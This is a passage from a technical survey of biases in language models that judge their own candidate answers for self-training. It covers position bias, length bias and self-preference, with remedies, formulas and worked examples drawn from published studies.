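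The remedy, called *balanced permutation*, averages a candidate's scores over all ten orders. Compared with ten readings in the usual order, this significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly lowered it. The correlation rose most for strongly biased judges, by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Ten random orders worked about as well. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

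The order affects which candidate becomes the training target, even when every candidate for a prompt is judged against the same rubric in the same order. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt and found that switching from the usual order to balanced permutation changed the winner in 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from near-ties, since the winner changed in 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which is nearly unbiased. The results don't show how often the new winner is better.

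### What the remedies do to the training data

The remedies for pairwise comparison differ in how many judge calls they need and how many pairs they keep. The table compares them using the earlier example, with a lead of 0.5 and an offset of 1. The calculations assume that the judge's two verdicts are independent draws.

| Method | Calls per pair | Pairs with a winner | Winners that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
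| Unbiased judge, for comparison | 1 | 100% | 62% |
| Random order | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Averaging the probabilities from both orders | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Discarding inconsistent pairs | 2 | 42% | 73% |
| Calling inconsistent pairs ties | 2 | 42% | 73% |

Randomising the order of the candidates requires no extra computation. Each verdict is still biased, but the bias no longer favours any particular kind of answer, so a systematic error becomes a random one. Candidates sampled independently from one policy are already in random order. The danger is greater when something else sets the order, such as a program that sorts candidates by length or always shows the current policy's answer before an older model's. The policy could then be rewarded for where its answer appears in the prompt.

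If each candidate is compared with several others, a developer can also balance how often each one is shown first. With five candidates arranged in a circle, showing each one before the next two puts every candidate first in two comparisons and second in two. This takes the same ten calls as before and prevents any candidate from being shown first every time by chance. It also reduces one source of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

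**Averaging both orders** works best when the developer can read the judge's probabilities, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did for their reward. In the example, the better answer always wins because its average probability is 0.60, which is above one half. The score is perfect only because the example assumes that the judge's only faults are chance and position. A real judge can also be wrong about quality, which averaging cannot fix.

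Averaging also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for two nearly equal answers, the average shrinks the judge's apparent sensitivity by a factor of

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

where $D$ is the first place's win rate minus the second's when the answers are equally good. With $b = 1$, the factor is 0.79, so a lead of 0.5 looks like one of about 0.4. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the factor is 0.36. In the same study, averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it had after a correction for position, although the median across 15 judges was 93%.

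The shrinkage does not change which answer wins, so it does not affect DPO, which doesn't use the size of the lead. It matters if the developer keeps only pairs above a certain margin or uses the average as a reward. Converting the probabilities to log-odds before averaging avoids the shrinkage. In the example, the better answer's log-odds are $d + b$ when it comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second, where $d$ is now its lead in log-odds without position bias. Their average is exactly $d$, and half their difference is $b$. Zhang and colleagues use the same relationship to separate quality from position, and point out that this cannot be done with a single order.

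**Discarding inconsistent pairs** gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. The better answer survives the filter with probability 0.82 × 0.38, or 31%, and the worse answer with probability 0.18 × 0.62, or 11%. The remaining 58% of pairs are lost. Among the survivors, the odds that the better answer won are

$$e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$$

so the offset cancels and the accuracy is $\sigma(2d)$, or 73%, however biased the judge is. The bias affects only how many pairs survive. With an offset of 3, the survivors would still be 73% right, but only 10% of pairs would be left. At the extreme is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons that Liu and colleagues examined. A developer with such a judge needs a different one.

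The filter removes as many right labels as wrong ones, because each discarded pair has one verdict for each candidate and a single call in random order would have been right half the time. With a budget of 2,000 calls, judging each pair once in random order labels 2,000 pairs, about 1,195 correctly and 805 wrongly. The filter uses two calls per pair, so it checks 1,000 pairs and keeps about 309 right labels and 114 wrong ones. The larger set may be better if training tolerates random errors, as it did in several of the experiments described earlier. Otherwise, the smaller set may be better.

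Filtering also changes the mix of the data. Only 42% of pairs with a lead of 0.5 survive, compared with 71% of pairs with a lead of 2, so the policy trains on a smaller share of close pairs. If the judge is wrong about quality, the filter reinforces the mistake. Suppose C is worse than B, but the judge scores it 0.5 higher. Judging such pairs once in random order labels 40% of them correctly, but only 27% of the pairs that survive the filter have the correct label.

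**Calling inconsistent pairs ties** is common in evaluation. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when GPT-5.1 prefers the same answer in both orders. For DPO, this amounts to discarding the pair, because a tie has no chosen and rejected answer. But if each candidate's score is its average result against the others, a tie adds half a point to both and records that they are close. Calling ties and discarding pairs both require judging every pair in both orders, which would have doubled the 600,000 comparisons in the reference-guided training described earlier.

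Researchers have largely not tested how much these choices affect the finished policy. Xu and colleagues did not train on their scores, and Zhang and colleagues leave selecting training data with their method to future work.

### Training the judge to be consistent

A developer can also train the bias out of the judge, which takes more work at the start but can then make the second call unnecessary. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 22,000 pairs of answers and already knew which answer in each pair was better. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and gave the judge a consistency reward only if it chose the better answer in both.

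They tested the judges on JudgeBench, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Guessing would score 25%. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 32.3% to 42.0% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48.6% to 60.0%. These gains combine better judgement with less position bias, since the reward required both. The trained judges still failed on 40% or more of the pairs, so a developer would have to repeat the swap test before relying on a single call per pair.

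Adding swapped pairs to the training data encourages consistency only indirectly, because the model learns from each order separately. *J4R* (2025) treats the two orders as versions of the same starting point and trains the judge to respond to both alike, and reports that this improves consistency and accuracy. *MJ1* (2026) applies a consistency reward to judges of images and text.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, applied the swap test to the judge's training data. They had GPT-4o judge labelled pairs in both orders and fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-32B model only on the judgements that were right both times. They kept the harder pairs for a second stage, in which the new judge wrote several judgements for each pair and DPO trained it to prefer the correct ones. The judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the standard instruction-tuned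 model of the same size. The score does not show how much of the gain came from reduced position bias.

All these methods use known labels, which a self-judge usually lacks. Without labels, a developer could still reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every swap test.

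## Length bias: the preference for longer answers

*Length bias* is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers more than their content justifies. It is easier to exploit than position bias, because training can change the length of a policy's answers but not their position in the judge's prompt.

It is hard to judge how much length an answer's content justifies. In the train example, candidate B is longer than A because it shows its working. A judge that prefers B may be rewarding a useful explanation or just the extra words, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone. Many prompts also have no correct length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could answer.

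### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge finds in an answer into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the answer, $x$ the prompt and $e$ the judge. *Desirability*, $D$, covers features that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Adding the two is an assumption, which Hu and colleagues tested by trying to change one part at a time. GPT-4 compared the altered answers with ordinary answers it had written itself.

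Answers repeated three times, which added words but no information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did badly. Asking for more detail raised the win rate to 65.8%, while asking for brevity cut it to 16.0%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have rewarded extra information rather than extra words, although the repetition and unrelated details were crude padding, and a judge may miss subtler kinds.

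Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare answers without the effect of length. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares every answer to a prompt with the same reference answer, whatever their lengths. AdapAlpaca has five reference answers per prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and uses the one in the same band as the answer being judged. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each of three kinds of GPT-4 answer won, as judged by people and by GPT-4.

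| Instruction to the writer | Usual reference, people | Usual reference, GPT-4 | Matched length, people | Matched length, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, matching the answers' lengths removed about two-thirds of the detailed answers' lead over 50%. The remaining lead should come mainly from desirability, because answers of similar length tend to contain similar amounts of information.

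People responded to length almost exactly as GPT-4 did. The win rate against the usual reference was higher for detailed answers than for concise ones, by 50.8 points with human judges and 49.9 points with GPT-4. Measured against human preference, then, GPT-4 had hardly any length bias here. Calling its preference a bias implies that people overrate long answers too. They may, since long answers have more room for errors that a reader can miss. Length matching cannot show whether they do, because it removes the credit for useful information along with the credit for padding.

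### Why measurements disagree

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. On MT-Bench, the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests the problem has almost disappeared. But Soumik (2026), in another study called *Judging the Judges*, found a strong bias in some of the same models. He gave judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no real difference in quality. He measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

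The scores were +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o scored −0.04, both close enough to zero to be chance in such a small test. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlations were only 0.001 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation between length and a judge's preference over a whole dataset can be near zero because a preference for long answers on some prompts offsets a preference for short ones on others. It can also be positive for an unbiased judge if the better answers happen to be longer. Expanded pairs isolate the length preference better because they hold the content roughly fixed, but a policy's real candidates seldom differ in length alone.

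Where the better answer is already known, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure:

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is shorter}}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 30 points. This measure suits an audit of training data because it shows how much more often the judge mislabels a pair when the better answer is shorter. It requires labels that are free of length bias, such as answer keys.

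Formatting can complicate these measurements, since longer answers often have headings and lists. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. For every judge but Llama, formatting had a larger effect than length.

### How a small bias grows in training

Suppose a policy writes equally good answers that average 200 words, and each is equally likely to be 20% shorter or 20% longer than average. The policy writes two candidates for each of 100 prompts, and when their lengths differ, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. Suppose also that the next policy's answers have the same average length as the winners and the same relative spread as before, and that the judge's bias stays the same.

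In the first round, 25 pairs contain two answers of 160 words, 25 contain two of 240, and 50 contain one of each. The longer answer wins 30 of these mixed pairs. In total, 55 winners have 240 words and 45 have 160, so the winners average 204 words.

In the second round, the candidates are about 163 or 245 words long, and the winners average 208. The average grows by only 2% per round, but this compounds to 244 words after ten rounds. A judge that always picked the longer answer would reach that length in about two rounds.

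DPO may increase length faster than this, because it learns from the contrast within each pair instead of matching the winners' average length. In the mixed pairs, the chosen answers are 16 words longer on average. If length is the only consistent difference, training can produce answers longer than those in the data.

Hu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model whose preference labels came from an outside judge. DPO made the answers about 40% to 45% longer and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.7 points for the 7B model, 6.5 for the 13B and 8.3 for the 70B. On the length-matched benchmark, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on length, but the two benchmarks use different references, so the gap between their gains is only a rough estimate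 of length's share.

A faulty judge does not always make answers longer, so a stable answer length does not prove that the judge is working. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a self-play experiment in which the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average as it accepted more of them, although answers lengthened when Zhou repeated the experiment with another model.

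### Choosing the shortest of the best

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which trains a model on its own answers and on its own judgements, corrects for length when it builds the preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each of them eleven times out of five. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores, the rule treats every answer with a score $S$ in the range

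$$S \geq (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

as good enough and chooses the shortest. The rejected answer is the longest one with

$$S \leq (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$$

The setting $\rho$ controls how large a drop in the judge's score the developer will accept for a shorter answer. At $\rho = 0$, the rule picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

Suppose five answers have scores of 4.8, 4.5, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.2, and lengths of 2,400, 1,700, 1,500, 2,200 and 1,600 characters, respectively. Without the rule, the highest-scoring answer is chosen and the lowest-scoring one is rejected, so the chosen answer is 800 characters longer. With $\rho = 0.4$, answers scoring at least 4.16 can be chosen, and those scoring at most 3.84 can be rejected. The rule chooses the shortest answer in the first group, which has 1,700 characters, and rejects the longest in the second, which has 2,200,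 so training on this pair favors the shorter answer.

The drawback is that the score gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8, which makes the label less certain. In the train example, the judge gave A to D scores of 3, 5, 4 and 1. With $\rho = 0.4$, both B and C count as good enough, so C, a wrong answer, would be chosen if it were slightly shorter than B.

The table shows results from the fourth round of training for a simpler version that did not train the model as a judge. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

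| Fourth round | Length in characters | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| No length rule ($\rho = 0$) | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Length filter at 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3 | 32.9 |

Without the rule, answers grew 5% longer in one round. They won more often, but not after correcting for length. The rule clearly controls length, but its effect on quality is less clear, because a difference of about one point over 805 prompts could be chance.

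The paper says that picking the highest and lowest scores leads to a "length explosion", but in this version's first three rounds, which ran with $\rho = 0$, the average length stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters. A filter in the first round removed pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters, which may have helped limit the length.

The full method needed more length correction. It used $\rho = 0.32$ in the second and third rounds, and answers still grew from 1,949 to 2,064 characters. In the fourth round, raising $\rho$ to 0.4 brought them down to 2,003 characters, compared with 2,212 without the rule. The paper reports no win rates for the full method without the rule, so the rule's effect on the final model's quality is unknown.

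### A judge trained with written reasons

A developer can also try to make the judge itself less sensitive to length. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee and colleagues trained two Llama-2-7B versions of SELF-JUDGE on labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback. One learned to give only a verdict, while the other learned to judge by a stated principle, such as honesty or helpfulness, and to give reasons after its verdict. After self-training, each model wrote up to 16 candidate answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and picked one by comparing them in pairs.

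As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, both judges selected longer answers, but the length grew more slowly with the judge trained on reasons. Lee and colleagues plot the lengths, which were roughly between 1,500 and 1,700, but don't give exact figures. The judge trained on reasons selected shorter and less repetitive answers, yet its win rate rose more, from 80.0% to 88.4%, while the verdict-only judge's rose from 80.8% to 84.5%. GPT-4 graded these comparisons and may favour long answers, but that bias cannot explain why the judge that selected shorter answers gained more.

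The experiment doesn't show that the reasons caused the difference. There are no length measurements for a judge trained on principles alone, and each judge selected from a different policy's answers. The reasons also come after the verdict, so they could have helped only by changing what the model learned in training.

The training labels may have added to the bias, because Lee and colleagues labelled the longer answer as better when two answers had the same overall score. A developer who wants a judge that ignores length would do better to drop tied pairs or break ties at random.

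### When correction goes too far

Newer evidence on correcting length bias comes from reward models, which are separate models trained to score answers numerically. Their biases may differ from those of self-judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A scorer without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either version.

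All five models showed some length bias. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing ordinary correct answers over wrong ones, but it usually chose the correct answers when they were wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

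Fein and colleagues then removed the bias from inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activations for wordy and for ordinary correct answers, and took the difference as a direction that represents length. With $p$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ as the activations for a new answer, the correction is

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

so the final score no longer depends on that direction. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, because the correction removed a penalty on long answers. That model had a positive correlation with length even while it was biased against length, so the correlation alone would have suggested the wrong remedy.

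The correction also worked when the models chose the best of 64 answers to the same question. On school mathematics, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, because length had little influence on these choices to begin with. The method needs access to a model's activations, which the developer of a self-judge has. Fein and colleagues did not test it on judges that write out a verdict or train policies with the corrected scores.

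### Length-controlled win rates

Even if the training data is free of length bias, the final evaluation may not be. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the benchmark by estimating how much length contributes to each model's wins. In simplified notation, their regression is

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + g_x\right)$$

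where $a$ is the model's general advantage over its opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures the effect of length, and $g_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The function $\tanh$ flattens out, so extra words matter less once the difference is already large. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

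On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction worked less well for some other models. For Claude 2.1, it narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a more detailed answer can be better for reasons other than its length.

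Hu and colleagues criticise length-controlled win rates for departing from human votes, but they compare the win rates with votes on answers of unequal length, which the method is not meant to predict. Their length-matched votes are a fairer test. On this small test, the method overcorrected for length. Its win rate was 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, 1.9 too low for the detailed ones and 9.5 too low for detailed answers that were also relevant and logical.

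The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. AlpacaEval does not check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If several rounds of biased self-judging have made nearly all of a policy's answers long, there is little data on how its short answers would fare, so the corrected win rate may be wrong for the models that most need correcting.

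## Does a model favour its own text?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. It may have no effect in a self-judge, because if every candidate comes from the same policy, a general preference for that policy's text raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm depends on why the judge rates its own text higher and on what that text is compared with.

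The judge may recognise the text as its own. It may favour text that it finds probable, which its own text usually is. Or the prompt may name the author, for example by calling a candidate "your previous answer". A simple model adds these effects to the quality the judge sees in an answer:

$$S(y) = Q(y) + a\,R(y) + \lambda\,\ell(y) + c\,L(y)$$

Here $Q$ is the perceived quality of answer $y$. $R$ is 1 if the judge recognises the answer as its own and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the average log probability per token that the judge gives the text, and $L$ is 1 if a label names the judge as the author. The constants $a$, $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength of each effect.

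In the train example, candidates B and C come from the same policy and carry no labels. If the judge recognises both or neither,

$$S(B) - S(C) = Q(B) - Q(C) + \lambda\,[\ell(B) - \ell(C)]$$

When a judge compares only its own answers and recognises them all, recognition gives none of them an advantage. The bias towards probable text remains and favours whichever answer is more typical of the model. Recognition still matters if the judge recognises only some of its answers. It also matters if the developer keeps every answer above a fixed score, because raising all the scores lets more wrong answers through. When one of the judge's own answers competes with a reference or another model's answer, recognition has its full effect.

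### Recognition, familiarity and labels

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models which of two news summaries was their own and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and self-preference rose with recognition. They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. The fine-tuning also made the models' verdicts more confident in general, which could have raised both measures.

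Testing the familiarity explanation requires a different comparison, between a judge's own text and other text to which it assigns equal probability. The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, $e^{-\ell}$, which is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted on pairs of answers. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often whether or not the judge had written it, so familiarity seemed to explain the whole effect.

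GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in that study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so the perplexity explanation remains untested for that model.

Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity, using a ratio that is 1 when there is no self-preference. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health conversations. On the programming tasks, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own, which suggests that recognition matters too. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues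 found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. They compared answers in different languages, though, so this is weak evidence about a model's own text.

The effect of authorship labels is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can keep the text fixed and change only the stated author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so it could not write in its own style. Judges then scored the selections out of seven. They scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, and all ten judges favoured the selections labelled as their own. The true author made no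 significant difference to the scores.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A developer can avoid these effects by leaving the author out of the prompt. The risk is greatest when the prompt deliberately names the author, as when a model judges and revises a draft it has been told is its own.

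Without labels, the average self-preference in the story experiment was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This figure adjusts for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern and should have seemed familiar to it. This argument holds only if a familiar choice of items has the same effect as familiar wording, which it may not. The average also hides large differences between judges.

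### How much judges differ

Models can differ widely in how they rate their own answers. In *UDA*, a study of how to remove judges' biases, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge one another's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, then converted the results into Elo ratings, which score each model by its wins and losses. GPT-4o rated itself 38% below the average rating it received from the other judges, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above. On a second set of prompts, self-ratings ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above.

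These percentages show the direction of each bias better than its size, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. The comparison also treats the other judges as correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull all the judges towards their consensus, which narrowed the range on the second set to between −15% and +4%. But they point out that a consensus keeps any bias that most judges share.

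Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold answer quality constant in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 prompts, and 20 other models compared their own answers with answers of nearly the same score. Self-preference was measured as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when comparing two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against 42%. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no significant bias either way.

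The baseline cannot remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs with consistent verdicts. Subtracting it therefore corrects for position bias, but a judge that prefers the style it writes in will still appear to favour itself.

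A better way to remove shared tastes is to have several models judge the same authors. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The analysis fits

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ chose author $i$'s text over the person's, $a_i$ is the general appeal of that author's text, and $b_j$ is the judge's general liking for model-written text. The remainder, $\gamma$, is the extra preference for its own text. It was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of five points.

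The models' shared preference was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. A judge may therefore favour a policy's candidates over a human-written reference even if it does not particularly favour its own text.

Some judges seem to favour text from their own or related models even after a correction of this kind. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges in several languages and subtracts both human preferences and the preferences of six control judges. It still finds a positive bias for most pairs of a judge and a related model that wrote the text.

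### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked with an answer key or a program. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

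That figure does not rule out bias towards the judge's own answers. The opponents included several small models, and a judge that always voted for itself would also score 96% if it were right in 96% of the disagreements. Cases where the judge was wrong and its opponent right are a better test. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones.

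Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, seem to find the opposite. They compared the win rate a model gave itself with the win rate it received from a panel of three other models. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B did so by only 2.1. Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it is right in 95% of disagreements and sticks to its wrong answer in 86% of the rest. It then wrongly votes for itself in 4.3% of disagreements. A weak model that is right in half of disagreements and sticks to half of its wrong answers does so in 25%.

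Even a judge that sticks to its own wrong answer may not be showing self-preference, since a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. To separate these two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as readily, authorship is not the reason. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that a judge gave to its own wrong answer when the other answer was right, and how many percentage points higher this was than for another model's wrong answer.

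| Judge | Mathematics, own wrong answer | Mathematics, excess | Factual questions, own wrong answer | Factual questions, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |

Across all their experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 showed no excess self-preference. Some large models still showed a substantial excess, although the figure of 20.0 for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions.

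If a developer adds a stronger model's answer to the policy's candidates and lets the policy choose, the policy will often reject the right answer on exactly the questions where it has something to learn. The label is wrong whether the cause is self-preference or a failure to understand the problem, so the distinction matters less for choosing training targets than for understanding the judge.

The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's style can reduce self-preference but cannot give the judge knowledge it lacks. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one style, the bias of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. A developer could have the model judge the rewritten answers and still train on the originals. Reasoning before the verdict should help with missing knowledge, and Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges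 less likely to stick to their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found that the benefit was inconsistent and that some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

### What a liking for probable text does to the targets

When all the candidates come from one policy, the liking for probable text is the part of self-preference most likely to affect the choice. Suppose the judge picks from a large pool of candidates, with each one's chance proportional to $e^{S}$. If the policy writes answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and all answers have $T$ tokens, the share of selected targets that are $y$ is

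$$q(y) \propto e^{Q(y)}\,p(y)^{1+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda/T$$

Among equally good answers, the bias increases the share of common ones at the expense of rare ones. Without the bias, $\kappa$ is 0 and the shares stay the same.

Suppose the policy has three correct ways to solve the train problem, each with a fixed wording. It counts forward from 14:50 in 70% of answers and converts both times to minutes in 25%. In the other 5%, it adds three hours to reach 17:50 and subtracts 25 minutes. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the shares among the selected targets are 81%, 17% and 1.5%. Accuracy does not change, but the third method loses more than two-thirds of its share. The chance that two targets use different methods falls from 44.5% to 31.1%.

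The cost is higher when the common answer is wrong. Selection then raises the share of right answers only if

$$e^{Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{wrong}}} > \left(\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The left side is the odds that the judge would prefer the right answer if both answers were equally familiar. If the policy is right 20% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, those odds must exceed 2, which means the judge must choose correctly in more than 67% of such comparisons. If the policy is right 1% of the time, the odds must exceed about 10, or 91% of comparisons. So the rarer a correct solution is, the better the judge must be at recognising it, although the policy could learn most from rare correct solutions.

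On easy questions the same bias can help, because the typical answer is usually right. Even among correct answers, typical ones can make good targets. In experiments by Hiss and colleagues, favouring answers that the policy had written with little uncertainty improved its accuracy on school mathematics, while relying on its own verdicts helped less or did harm. Some methods deliberately build in this preference by rewarding the policy's confidence directly.

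The loss of variety is predicted from the measured preference. Wataoka and colleagues studied verdicts on existing conversations and did not train a model on those verdicts or measure the variety of the winners. Their pairs also came from different models, whereas candidates from one policy probably differ less in perplexity, which would weaken the effect. A developer can check for the bias with little extra computation, because the policy already computes the probability of every token as it writes. Among equally good answers to the same prompt, those picked by a judge without this bias should be no more probable, on average, than those it rejects.

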